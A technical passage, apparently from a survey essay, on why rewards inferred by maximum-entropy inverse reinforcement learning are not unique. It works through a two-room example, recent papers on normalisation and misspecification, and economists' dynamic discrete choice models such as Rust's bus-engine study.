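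Another approach is to limit the weights in advance. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) requires the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the length of the weight vector. A continuous loss has a minimum on a closed and bounded set, so either limit guarantees that a minimum exists.

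Bounding the weights does not guarantee a unique minimum. In the two rooms, every point between (1, 0) and (−1/3, 2/3) fits perfectly and has absolute weights that sum to at most 1. A tighter bound can leave a single answer, but only by ruling out all the weights that fit. For example, if the weight vector's length can be at most 0.3, the unique solution is (0.13, 0.27), and under the model the agent goes to y only 58.3% of the time.

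### Fixing the average reward in each state

The methods described so far select a reward as a by-product. Several papers from 2025 instead state a selection rule explicitly and study how well an algorithm can carry it out.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses a normalisation, meaning a rule, not taken from the demonstrations, that picks one reward from an observationally equivalent set. The analyst chooses a reference policy μ and a number g(s) for each state, and requires that

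Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s)

The average reward in each state, weighted by μ, must equal g. Fixing the reward of one action in each state is a special case.

Exactly one of the rewards that fit the behaviour meets this requirement. If two did, their difference would be a shaping term that averages to zero under μ, so ψ(s) would equal γ times the expected ψ at the next state under μ. As with the shaping columns in the rank test, this is possible only if ψ is zero.

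The unique reward has a closed form. We first solve

Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Σₐ′ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)]

and then subtract from Q its own μ-average in each state and add g(s). The first step is to estimate π, which is a classification problem, and the second is to solve for Q by repeated regression, hence the paper's title. Features play no part in choosing the reward, although the regressions may use them.

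In the two-room example, a natural-looking choice is to weight both actions equally and set g to zero. This gives (−0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), which is the arrival reward minus a constant. To get the true reward (0, 0, 1, 1) with equal weights, the analyst would have to set g to 0 in x and 1 in y. Choosing those values requires already knowing how much the demonstrator likes each room.

The paper's experiments use simulated data to compare the new method with DeepPQR, an earlier method that needs enough observations of a reference action, whose reward is known. When the reference action was rare and there were 200 trajectories, the new method's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. In a test with 40 actions, the new method's error stayed below 0.5, while DeepPQR's rose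 above 4. These results are good evidence that the new method uses data more efficiently. They don't test the choice of normalisation, because the simulated agent's true reward for the reference action was zero.

In another experiment, g came from a second dataset that recorded states and noisy measurements of the reward, but no actions. This g is not arbitrary, because it is based on measurements of the reward. With 5,000 of these trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when the same method used the reference action.

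The method works with log probabilities, so the paper's error bound gets worse as the demonstrator's rarest action becomes less likely. If the demonstrator never takes some action, that action's log probability is minus infinity. The paper suggests keeping estimated probabilities away from zero, so someone again has to decide how large the reward can get.

### The smallest reward

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) chooses the compatible reward with the smallest mean square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it in the long run. Since log π is itself a compatible reward, this is the same as subtracting from log π the shaping term closest to it under the same weighting. The result is always unique, because for γ below 1 every nonzero ψ produces a nonzero shaping term.

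For the two rooms, the rule gives (−0.373, 0.027, 0.227, −0.173). Adding 0.373 to every entry gives (0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2), the reward that plain descent from zero returned. The match is a coincidence of this example. In the long run, whether the demonstrator is in y now and whether it will be there next are independent and equally variable, so minimising the variance of the reward is the same as minimising the sum of the squared weights.

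The rule needs no features, so its result can't depend on their units, but it does depend on the environment. Apart from a constant, for a demonstrator whose true reward is 1 for being in y, the rule gives 0.2 for being in y and 0.4 for heading there on the ordinary floor, but 0.08 and 0.28 on the slippery floor. The demonstrator's tastes are the same on both floors, so a reward chosen this way isn't a stable description of them.

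Belomestny and colleagues write that the least-squares step selects a representative of the compatible rewards but does not remove the ambiguity without an additional criterion. Their main results concern how fast an estimate approaches that representative. When the state has d dimensions and the soft Q-values have smoothness β, the squared error shrinks roughly as N^(−2β/(2β + d)), where N is the number of observed steps. For d = 2 and β = 2, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data. For compatible rewards with a fixed shaping function, they also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no estimator can do much better on that problem.

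### The fewest changes

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies a finite horizon and allows the reward to change from step to step, which makes the ambiguity much worse. One of its rules is to choose a reward that changes as few times as possible. A fast algorithm solves this problem exactly, although problems of this type are usually hard to solve exactly. The algorithm starts at the last step and finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain. It then starts a new stretch and continues backwards until it reaches the first step.

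This rule can choose between the presence and arrival rewards if the two-room agent stops after a fixed number of steps. With the presence reward, the agent chooses each action half the time at the last step, because it will stop before it can collect anything for being in y. With the arrival reward, it still heads for y 62.2% of the time at that step. An arrival reward can explain the behaviour of the agent with the presence reward only if it disappears at the last step, which counts as a change. The presence reward explains that behaviour without any changes, so the rule selects it.

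In this case, assuming that tastes don't change determines the reward up to an additive constant. That constant always remains free because, with a fixed number of steps, adding the same amount to every reward affects neither the behaviour nor the number of changes. The rule would also be wrong about an agent that actually liked arriving in y and lost interest at the end.

Their other rule is to find the smallest number of features that can express the rewards at all time steps, without fixing the features in advance. This means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard, so they solve a convex approximation instead. The smallest set of features may not be the right one, though, because a reward that stays constant over time needs only a single feature, the reward itself.

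### Choosing for a purpose

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and then use it as if it were the true one. They propose that the analyst instead start from the reward's intended use, specify a loss for each possible decision under each possible true reward, and make the decision whose worst-case loss over all compatible rewards is smallest. They call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that use.

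Their setting has a finite horizon and rewards between 0 and 1, but we can apply the idea to the two rooms. Suppose we want to predict how often the demonstrator will head for y if the discount factor rises to 0.9. The compatible rewards with all entries between 0 and 1 give predictions from 59.1% to 71.1%. The safest forecast is the midpoint, 65.1%, which can be wrong by at most 6 percentage points and would be accurate enough for some purposes.

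Under the same compatible rewards, the value to the demonstrator of starting in y instead of x could be anywhere from −1/3 to 1. The best answer is 1/3, which could be off by as much as 2/3, so we can't tell whether the demonstrator would rather start in y. But if we ask how much better one policy is than another from the same start, in the same rooms and with the same discount factor, all compatible rewards give the same answer, so the uninformativeness is zero.

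Without limits on the rewards, the forecast for γ = 0.9 could be anything between 0% and 100%, and the worst-case approach would not give a useful answer. Because the temperature is fixed at 1, limiting the rewards to between 0 and 1 is itself an assumption about the demonstrator.

When the final product is a reward rather than a forecast or a policy, the safest choice might not fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli compare it to the centre of a set, which can lie outside the set. If even the safest choice has too large a worst-case loss, they recommend collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee.

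## What do unique weights mean when the features cannot express the true reward?

In most of the cases so far, at least one reward in the feature span reproduces the demonstrator's policy. In practice, an analyst can easily choose features for which no such reward exists. The feature span is then misspecified, but the method doesn't detect this. The curvature of the dual loss doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so there is still exactly one best weight vector if the features pass the rank test and the demonstrator gives every action some probability.

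### The closest behaviour in the span

To see what that weight vector means, we can compare the demonstrator's choices with the model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single decision in state s, it is

Σₐ π_D(a|s) log(π_D(a|s)/π_θ(a|s))

where π_D is the demonstrator's policy and π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for weights θ. This is the extra log loss a forecaster expects from predicting with π_θ instead of π_D. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies agree in that state.

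Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove an identity that links this divergence to reward. Take any reward r and any policy π. The best possible total of reward and entropy under r, minus the total that π achieves, equals the temperature times the KL divergence from π's distribution over trajectories to that of the soft-optimal policy for r. Their proof is for a finite horizon, but the discounted version follows from the link between the dual loss and likelihood. With unlimited data, L(θ) is the expected discounted log loss from predicting the demonstrator's actions with π_θ. Predicting them with π_D would give a log loss of H(π_D), and the KL divergences measure the extra loss, so

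L(θ) = H(π_D) + D(θ)

where H(π_D) is the demonstrator's causal entropy and D(θ) is the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences at the states the demonstrator visits. (D(θ) is also the divergence between whole trajectories if each has a chance of 1 − γ of ending after every step.)

The weights don't affect H(π_D), so minimising the dual loss is the same as minimising the divergence D(θ). **With unlimited data, the method returns the reward in the span whose soft-optimal behaviour is closest to the demonstrator's.** The smallest divergence is zero if the span can express the demonstrator's policy. Otherwise it is positive, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's error bounds also hold for misspecified spans. Under these bounds, the estimated weights approach the best weights at the usual rate, and the fitted policy's divergence from the demonstrator approaches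 the smallest value the span allows.

The reward in the span of the features that is numerically closest to the true reward need not produce the closest behaviour. The data also don't determine which reward is numerically closest, because observationally equivalent rewards can have different nearest points in the span.

### A preference that changes sign

Suppose a third analyst of the two rooms uses only the feature "chooses go", which is 1 for go and 0 for stay in either room. This feature passes the rank test. With weight θ, both rooms have the same soft value, so the model's probability of go is 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) in both. The demonstrator, whose true reward is still 1 for each step in y, chooses go 62.2% of the time in x but only 37.8% in y, so no value of θ can reproduce both numbers.

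The best weight θ makes the model's feature expectation, 2/(1 + exp(−θ)), equal to the demonstrator's discounted number of go choices. This number depends on where the demonstrations begin, because the demonstrator makes more of its early choices, which are discounted least, in the starting room.

| | Demonstrations start in x | Demonstrations start in y |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted visits to x and y | 1.378 and 0.622 | 0.378 and 1.622 |
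| Demonstrated feature expectation | 1.092 | 0.848 |
| Best weight on "chooses go" | 0.185 | −0.307 |
| Model's probability of go in either room | 54.6% | 42.4% |
| Dual loss at the minimum | 1.378 | 1.363 |
| Divergence from the demonstrator | 0.052 | 0.037 |

The demonstrator has the same reward and policy in both datasets, but seems to like choosing go in one and to dislike it in the other. If 62.2% of the demonstrations started in x and the rest in y, the best weight would be zero. Each of these weights is the unique minimizer of a strictly convex loss.

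Standard errors would not reveal the problem either. The large-sample formula from the earlier example remains valid for a misspecified span. With 1,000 long demonstrations, it gives a standard error of 0.033 for the positive weight and 0.040 for the negative one, so both would look highly significant. The standard error measures how far the estimate might be from the best weight in the span, which differs between the two starting rooms.

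Neither fit imitates the demonstrator well. Predicting the demonstrator's actions with a fair coin gives a divergence of 0.061, and the best weight reduces this by only 14% when the demonstrations start in x. The fitted policy matches the demonstrator's discounted number of room changes, but under the true reward it earns only 0.522 from x, compared with 0.622 for the demonstrator and 0.5 for the coin-tosser. Matching the features guarantees equal reward only for rewards in their span. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend copying the policy directly when a simple class of policies contains the demonstrator's policy but no reward in the span induces it.

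The dependence on the starting room can be used to check the model. With the feature "being in y", the fitted weight is 1 from either starting room, because that one weight reproduces the whole policy. If refitting to demonstrations with different starting states changes the weights by more than sampling error, something in the model is wrong.

### What the data can test

We can make this kind of check exact if the demonstrator's policy π_D gives every action positive probability and every state is reachable. Some reward in the feature span then induces π_D if and only if log π_D is the sum of a reward in that span and a shaping term in the subspace U.

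One direction follows from the soft equations, in which log π_θ equals a reward in the span minus a shaping term. The other direction uses log π_D as a reward. Its soft value is zero in every state because the action probabilities sum to 1, so its soft-optimal policy is π_D. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call rewards of this form "myopic", since an agent with such a reward can ignore the future. If log π_D is the sum of a reward in the span and a shaping term, that reward also induces π_D, because shaping does not change the soft-optimal policy.

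The number of restrictions this places on the policy follows from counting dimensions. A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. If d weights are unique, the policies that the span can express form a set with d dimensions. The data can therefore test

|S|(|A| − 1) − d

restrictions. With four actions in a 36-cell grid, for example, 20 unique weights leave 88 restrictions.

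Each restriction can be stated in terms of log loss. Suppose two agents start in the same state and have the same feature expectation. If the span can express π_D, then π_D must have the same expected discounted log loss on both agents, because every reward in the span and every shaping term has the same expected discounted total for both. This holds for "being in y", where, as seen earlier, the demonstrator's policy had a log loss of 1.326 on the demonstrator, the settler and the bouncer. For "chooses go", the fitted policy changes rooms as often as the demonstrator, but π_D has a log loss of 1.326 on the demonstrator and 1.426 on the fitted policy. The restriction therefore fails, so the span cannot express π_D.

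In the two rooms, one weight leaves one restriction, which we can state directly as a condition on the policy:

| The only feature | Restriction on the policy | Demonstrator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Being in y" | Leaves x as often as it stays in y | 62.2% and 62.2% | Accepted |
| "Next room is y" | Leaves x as often as it stays in y | 62.2% and 62.2% | Accepted |
| "Chooses go" | Leaves x as often as it leaves y | 62.2% and 37.8% | Rejected |

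About 65 recorded choices in each room give an 80% chance of rejecting "chooses go" at the 5% significance level. No amount of data will separate the first two features, because their spans become the same set once we add U to each.

Adding features removes restrictions on which policies the model can fit. With both "being in y" and "chooses go", d reaches its maximum of 2 and the weights are still unique. The demonstrator's weights are (1, 0), which is correct. But the model also fits the settler's behaviour perfectly, with weights of 1.67 on being in y and −1.10 on choosing go, and it can do the same for any other policy that gives every action positive probability. Two columns of random numbers would fit these policies just as well. Since a perfect fit is guaranteed, it is no evidence for the features.

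A finite horizon allows more tests if the reward stays constant over time. Shehab and colleagues point out that some time-varying policies are then not soft-optimal for any reward, even one that the features cannot express, and they give a linear-algebra test for this. For example, over ten steps in the two rooms, starting in x, a policy has 19 free probabilities. A reward has four entries, but adding a constant to all of them does not change the soft-optimal policy, so only three are free. That leaves 16 restrictions to test against the data.

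A rejection doesn't show which assumption failed. If the demonstrator cares only about being in y but is more careful there than in x, it will stay in y more often than it leaves x. The test will then reject "being in y" even though the feature is right, because the model of the demonstrator's randomness is wrong.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Skalse and Abate study errors of this second kind in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In such errors, the demonstrator generates its policy from its reward in one way and the analyst assumes another. Skalse and Abate call the analyst's assumption robust to an error if every reward that fits the behaviour is still close enough to the true one.

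For the maximum causal entropy model, they first require the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. They prove that the only modelling error this allows is a wrong weight on the entropy, called the temperature. If the temperature in the two rooms were really 2, for instance, the demonstrator would head for y 56.2% of the time. An analyst who assumed a temperature of 1 would then estimate a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, which halves the reward but doesn't change the ranking of policies.

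Errors in the discount factor or transition probabilities are far more harmful. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where two rewards are close exactly when optimising one instead of the other loses little. They show that if either quantity is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to lie within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true reward. They describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal. The result for the discount factor requires an environment in which actions make some difference. This matters for human data because, as they note, much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, not exponentially, so no single value of γ would be right.

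Such a small error in the discount factor can have a large effect because shaping terms can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.5 but the analyst uses 0.49. The analyst then believes that adding ψ(s) − 0.49 E[ψ(s′)] to a reward does not change behavior. At the true discount factor, this is a shaping term plus 0.01 E[ψ(s′)]. If ψ is −100 in y and 0 in x, the extra part is a penalty of 1 for arriving in y. An agent with the new reward would head for y only 37.8% of the time at the true discount factor, although the analyst's model predicts that it behaves just like the demonstrator.

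A restricted span can prevent this by excluding the large shaping terms. With the single feature "being in y", an analyst who used a discount factor of 0.49 would get a weight of 1.02, which is almost right. The theorem is about the worst of all the rewards that fit, so not every analysis with a slightly wrong discount factor fails badly. But this protection comes from the choice of features, so it is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing them.

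When the transition probabilities are wrong, minimizing the dual loss also no longer maximizes the likelihood. Suppose the floor is slippery and each action succeeds 80% of the time, but the analyst believes actions always succeed. A demonstrator with the true reward aims for y 57.4% of the time and arrives there 54.5% of the time. With "being in y" as the feature, maximizing the likelihood of the actions gives a weight of 0.60, while minimizing the dual loss, which matches the time spent in y, gives 0.36. With the correct transition probabilities, both methods would give 1.

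Skalse and Abate also prove that the model isn't robust to small changes in the policy itself. If a demonstrator heads for y 50.5% of the time, the implied weight on being in y is 0.04. At 49.5%, the weight would be −0.04, and the ranking of policies would reverse. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, like these, and that setting a minimum size for the reward would be a natural response.

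These theorems don't cover the analyst who used "chooses go". Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness requires that the assumed model be able to produce any policy the demonstrator might show. The maximum causal entropy model meets this requirement when every reward is allowed and the demonstrator gives every action positive probability, but not when the span is too small. In that case the KL identity describes the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is close to the demonstrator's reward.

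### Reading weights as preferences

Applied studies often interpret fitted weights as what people or animals want. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of Airbus approaches to one high-plateau airport. They sorted each moment of flight into one of 27 states, by whether the aircraft was sinking too fast, turning or changing speed, and fitted a linear reward to the flights of pilots they classed as experts. The fitted reward weights lateral and speed stability 1.6 times as heavily as vertical stability. They write that a learned reward "directly encodes which actions are preferred and by how much".

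In one check, they selected the experts by a criterion that ignored standard operating procedures, and the resulting reward was highly correlated with the original one. This is good evidence that the weights don't depend on one definition of an expert, but it doesn't show that the features can express what the pilots want. As with the settler and the bouncer, fitted weights can agree across demonstrators even when no reward in the span explains their behaviour.

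The ratio of 1.6 may also be misleading. Chen and colleagues note that the sink rate of a stable approach varies with the wind and the aircraft's mass and energy, none of which their 27 states record directly. If experts adjust their descent for these factors, their vertical speed will look less consistent, and the fit may give vertical stability a low weight even if they care about it as much as anything else.

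We could use the data to test for problems like this. Chen and colleagues allow 135 transitions between the 27 states. If we treat each allowed transition as an action, a policy has 135 − 27 = 108 free probabilities, and three unique weights would leave 105 restrictions on them. A direct test would compare the fitted policy with the observed frequency of each transition. Another easy check would be to refit the weights to approaches that begin in different states.

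Studies of mice have used other checks. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) recovers time-varying linear reward weights and presents such rewards as insight into the internal factors that drive an animal's decisions. It tests the method in simulated environments with known rewards and inspects plots of the inferred rewards in discrete settings. Simulations can show that an algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show whether a real mouse's reward lies in the span of the features.

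In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) inferred the changing objectives of mice hunting crickets or learning a labyrinth. They report that their models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of realistic behaviour. Held-out prediction can expose a misspecified span, but only against the right benchmark. In the two rooms, "chooses go" has an expected log loss of 1.378 when the demonstrations start in x, which is lower than the coin-tosser's 1.386. The misfit becomes clear only when compared with a policy estimated directly from the actions, without any reward, whose log loss approaches 1.326 as the data grow. Simulated behaviour can mislead too, because a model that matches the number of room changes by construction will reproduce that number however badly it describes the agent.

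## How do economists choose the restriction that makes the reward unique?

Economists met this problem before machine learning researchers did. They used dynamic discrete choice models to infer the preferences of workers, firms and shoppers from their choices over time. In a footnote to his 1987 study of bus engines, John Rust described his work as the "inverse" of the usual task of finding an optimal strategy.

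### The same model under another name

In these models, each action's payoff at each step is the reward r(s, a) plus a private shock, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep or a late delivery. The agent sees the shocks before choosing and picks the action with the highest total of reward, shock and expected future value. The analyst never sees the shocks, so the choices look random to the analyst even though the agent does not value randomness.

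Economists usually assume that the shocks are independent and follow an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Kang proves that if these shocks have mean zero and the standard scale, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the soft-optimal policy. The shock of a chosen action then averages −log π(a|s), which is larger for unlikely actions because they are chosen only when their shocks are unusually favourable. Averaging this over the actions gives the entropy of the choice, so the term that looks like a taste for randomness in the maximum-entropy model is the benefit of being able to respond to shocks in the economists' model.

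The estimation methods also match. Rust's algorithm solves the agent's planning problem for the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices more likely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that Rust's algorithm has the same gradient as maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning when the reward is linear in features. The paper's gradients average over everything the expert might do, so the two methods can still differ in a finite sample if transitions are random.

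### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used ten years of Zurcher's records to infer the costs behind these decisions. The main analysis covers 104 buses and 8,156 monthly decisions, of which only 60 were replacements.

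The state is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. The rewards are

r(x, keep) = −c(x)

r(x, replace) = −RC − c(0)

where c(x) is the monthly operating cost at mileage x and RC is the cost of a replacement. In Rust's preferred version, c(x) rises in a straight line from c(0) = 0. The reward is then linear in two features, with one weight for replacing an engine and one for the mileage of an engine that is kept.

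For the 37 buses bought in 1975, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, the estimated replacement cost is 10.08, with a standard error of 1.58. Both figures are in units of utility, because choices alone don't determine the dollar scale. The actual cost in Zurcher's accounts was $7,513, so one unit is worth about $746. On this scale, each extra 5,000 miles adds $1.70 to a bus's monthly costs, compared with $3.75 for the newer buses. This would explain why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines about 57,600 miles sooner, even though each replacement cost 25% more.

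Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same whatever its mileage, which makes these weights unique once c(0) is set to 0. To see why, suppose we add a shaping term ψ(x) − γ E[ψ(x′)] to the reward. A replacement resets the mileage, so the expected ψ after it doesn't depend on the old engine's mileage. The shaping term for replacing is therefore ψ(x) minus a constant, and the replacement cost stays the same at every mileage only if ψ is constant. A constant ψ adds the same amount to every reward, and setting c(0) = 0 rules that out.

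This argument works for any cost function c, linear or not. There are 180 rewards and 90 free choice probabilities, and Rust's two assumptions supply exactly the 90 missing restrictions. If c can have any shape, the model can therefore fit any behaviour in which both actions have positive probability, so the data can't be used to test whether the replacement cost is constant. Requiring c to be linear adds 88 testable restrictions. Rust could not reject them, but he could not reject several other shapes either.

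Rust estimated the replacement cost from Zurcher's choices and assumed only that it didn't vary with mileage. Kang and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* both incorrectly describe him as having fixed the reward of one action in advance.

### Was Zurcher looking ahead?

Rust also tested whether Zurcher considered future costs at all, by comparing models with discount factors of 0.9999 and zero. The table shows the log-likelihood of the replacement decisions for all 104 buses. Numbers closer to zero mean a better fit.

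| Shape of the cost function | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.25 | −306.64 |
| Square root | −299.31 | −302.70 |
| Quadratic | −297.94 | −299.33 |
| Cubic | −296.52 | −296.41 |
| Any shape | −261.64 | −261.64 |

If the cost function is linear, the tests strongly reject the model in which Zurcher is short-sighted. If it is cubic, that model fits slightly better than the forward-looking one, and if it can take any shape, the two fit equally well. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) replicated these tests after resolving discrepancies in how the data had been processed, but replication cannot remove the dependence on the shape of the cost function.

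A quantity is identified from the data if every reward that fits the data gives it the same value. Economists call it identified by functional form if the rewards agree only because the analyst has assumed a shape for the reward that rules out the rewards that would give a different value. The standard error can be small in either case, so the analyst can't tell from the regression output which kind of identification it is.

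Rust wrote that the discount factor cannot be inferred without prior knowledge of the utility function, and then argued from what he knew about buses. His estimates for the short-sighted model imply that the monthly costs of a 1975 bus rise by about $70 for every 5,000 miles, about 40 times as fast as in the forward-looking model. Zurcher had told him that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage, which is a good reason to believe that Zurcher looked ahead. This evidence comes from Zurcher's testimony rather than the replacement records.

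### Setting one action to zero

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. They also showed that if we know the reward of one action in every state, as well as the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, behaviour determines all the other rewards. Economists therefore usually choose a reference action, such as doing nothing, and set its reward to zero in every state.

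Kang gives a constructive proof. If the reference action a₀ has zero reward, the soft equations give

V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′)]

where the expectation is over the next state after a₀. This is one linear equation per state, and the solution is unique because γ is below 1. Once we know V, the earlier formula gives every other reward:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

In the two rooms, "stay" is the natural reference action. The demonstrator stays in x with probability 0.3775, so V(x) = 0.974 + 0.5V(x), which gives V(x) = 1.948. It stays in y with probability 0.6225, and the same calculation gives V(y) = 0.948. The reward for going from x is then −0.474 + 1.948 − 0.474 = 1, and the reward for going from y is −0.974 + 0.948 − 0.974 = −1.

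The unique answer is therefore (0, 1, 0, −1), the alternative to the true reward already discussed. It fits the demonstrator's behavior exactly, but at a discount factor of 0.9 it predicts heading for y with probability 0.525 instead of 0.711. An economist who chose "go" as the reference action would get a different unique answer.

| What the analyst fixes | Fitted reward | Heads for y, γ = 0.5 | Heads for y, γ = 0.9 |
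|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" gives 0 in both rooms | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 62.2% | 52.5% |
| "Go" gives 0 in both rooms | (−0.33, 0, 0.33, 0) | 62.2% | 65.3% |
| "Stay" gives 0 in x and 1 in y | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Only the last row gives the true reward, and choosing it would again require knowing the demonstrator's tastes in advance.

### Is the normalisation harmless?

Kang calls the reference action "a *normalization*, not a restriction", meaning that it fixes the level of the reward without limiting the preferences the reward can represent. This is true of one-off choices. Someone choosing once between tea and coffee behaves the same way if we add 5 to the utility of both, so we lose nothing by setting the utility of tea to zero.

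When actions affect which room the agent is in next, adding 5 to the reward of both actions in room y alone changes behaviour, because y becomes a better place to be and the agent goes there more often. To leave behaviour unchanged, we would also have to subtract reward from actions that lead to y, as a shaping term does. Setting "stay" to zero in both rooms therefore assumes that staying in y is no better than staying in x. The true reward (0, 0, 1, 1) violates that assumption, so the normalisation rules it out. Data from the observed environment can never show that the normalisation is wrong, because we can fit any policy that gives every action positive probability there with a reward that sets "stay" to zero.

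Whether the choice of restriction matters depends on what the analyst wants to predict. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) derives the exact conditions under which a prediction about a changed environment is the same for every reward that fits the data. For changes that are linear in the reward, apart from a known addition, we can restate the paper's condition using shaping terms. **Every reward that fits predicts the same behaviour exactly when the change turns every shaping term of the old environment into a shaping term of the new one.** Two rewards that fit the old data differ by a shaping term, so they predict the same behaviour after the change only if the transformed difference still has no effect on behaviour.

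Adding a known amount to some rewards passes this test, because the amount cancels when we compare two rewards. For example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every "go" in the two rooms has the same predicted effect under all three rewards in the table. Multiplying every reward by the same number also passes, and so does removing an action if the other actions still lead to the same places.

Predictions usually depend on the chosen restriction when the discount factor or the transition probabilities change, because both appear in the formula for a shaping term. They also depend on it when one action's reward changes by a percentage. For example, doubling the reward for going from x has no effect under the true reward, which is zero there, but adds 1 under the reward with "stay" set to zero. The same problem arises when one group of agents is given another group's reward for a single action.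 Economists often simulate this, for instance by asking how firms would behave with another market's entry costs.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a simulated firm to show how wrong a percentage change can be. Each period, the firm decides whether to be active in a market. It pays an entry cost when it starts up and a fixed cost in each later period it stays active, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Economists can rarely observe these quantities, so they often set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. The last three rows of the table give the probability that an inactive firm enters when demand is at its middle level.

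| | Truth | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Enters, no subsidy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Enters, subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Enters, subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |

The three columns differ only by shaping terms. With a discount factor of 0.95, setting ψ = −10 for an already active firm turns the true rewards into those of the second column, and ψ = 110 gives the third. All three therefore give the same predictions for existing behaviour and for a subsidy of known size. But the entry cost in the second column is negative, so a subsidy of 10% of that cost is actually a tax, and predicted entry falls. In the third column, a 10% subsidy is larger than the entire true entry cost.

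Rust's study ends with a forecast of this kind, a curve showing how Zurcher's demand for engines would vary with their price. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that behaviour alone doesn't determine this curve if we read the price changes as percentages of the replacement cost. Using dollar amounts wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Rust calculated the dollar value of a unit of utility by dividing the actual cost of a replacement by his estimate of RC, which depends on his restrictions.

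### What can justify a restriction?

A defender of this approach can reply that a restriction is a factual claim about the world, which the analyst can support with theory or measurements. For example, rebuilding an engine in the company's own workshop probably does cost about the same whatever the engine's mileage, and we could in principle look up a firm's scrap value.

If the claim is right, it can correct predictions that would otherwise be wrong. The simulated firm's entry cost, scrap value and fixed cost don't depend on demand, so the remaining shaping terms depend only on whether the firm is active. Those terms stay the same if demand becomes more volatile, because the firm has no influence on demand. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues make the three levels of demand equally likely in every period, the predicted probability of entry at middle demand therefore falls from 87.5% to 87.0%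 in all three columns. Rolland and colleagues argue that heavily parameterised economic models don't generalise to new dynamics, and they prefer to observe experts in several environments. The simulated firm is a counterexample, but only because its restrictions are true.

Measurements sometimes show that such restrictions are false. In shipping, Kalouptsidi used the prices of new and demolished ships to measure entry costs and scrap values. Kalouptsidi found that scrap values varied widely with market conditions, so a model that set them to zero or any other constant would have been wrong.

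In an earlier model of how American landowners decide each year whether to plant crops, Paul Scott set the cost or benefit of switching to zero for land left out of crops. Kalouptsidi and colleagues checked this restriction by using the resale prices of fields as measurements of V(s), the value of owning a field in a given state. Behaviour leaves exactly one value per state undetermined, so these prices can replace the restriction, provided that they reflect what the land is worth to its owner.

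The price data led them to reject the zeros. With the zeros, the estimated average cost of planting is $722 an acre if the field had crops the year before and $2,584 if it had been out of crops for a year. With the price data, the estimates are $1,229 and $1,119. The second pair is more plausible because a year of rest lets the soil recover, which should make planting less expensive.

Both versions predict the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. Behaviour determines how much crop returns matter to landowners, so raising those returns is like adding a known amount to the reward, and the prediction doesn't depend on which restriction fixes the switching costs. The predictions differ for a fertiliser tax, which the study represents as a rise in replanting costs equal to a tenth of the benefit of resting a field for a year. The version with price data predicts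 less cropland, while the version with zeros predicts more because its estimated benefit of resting a field is negative, which turns the tax into a subsidy.

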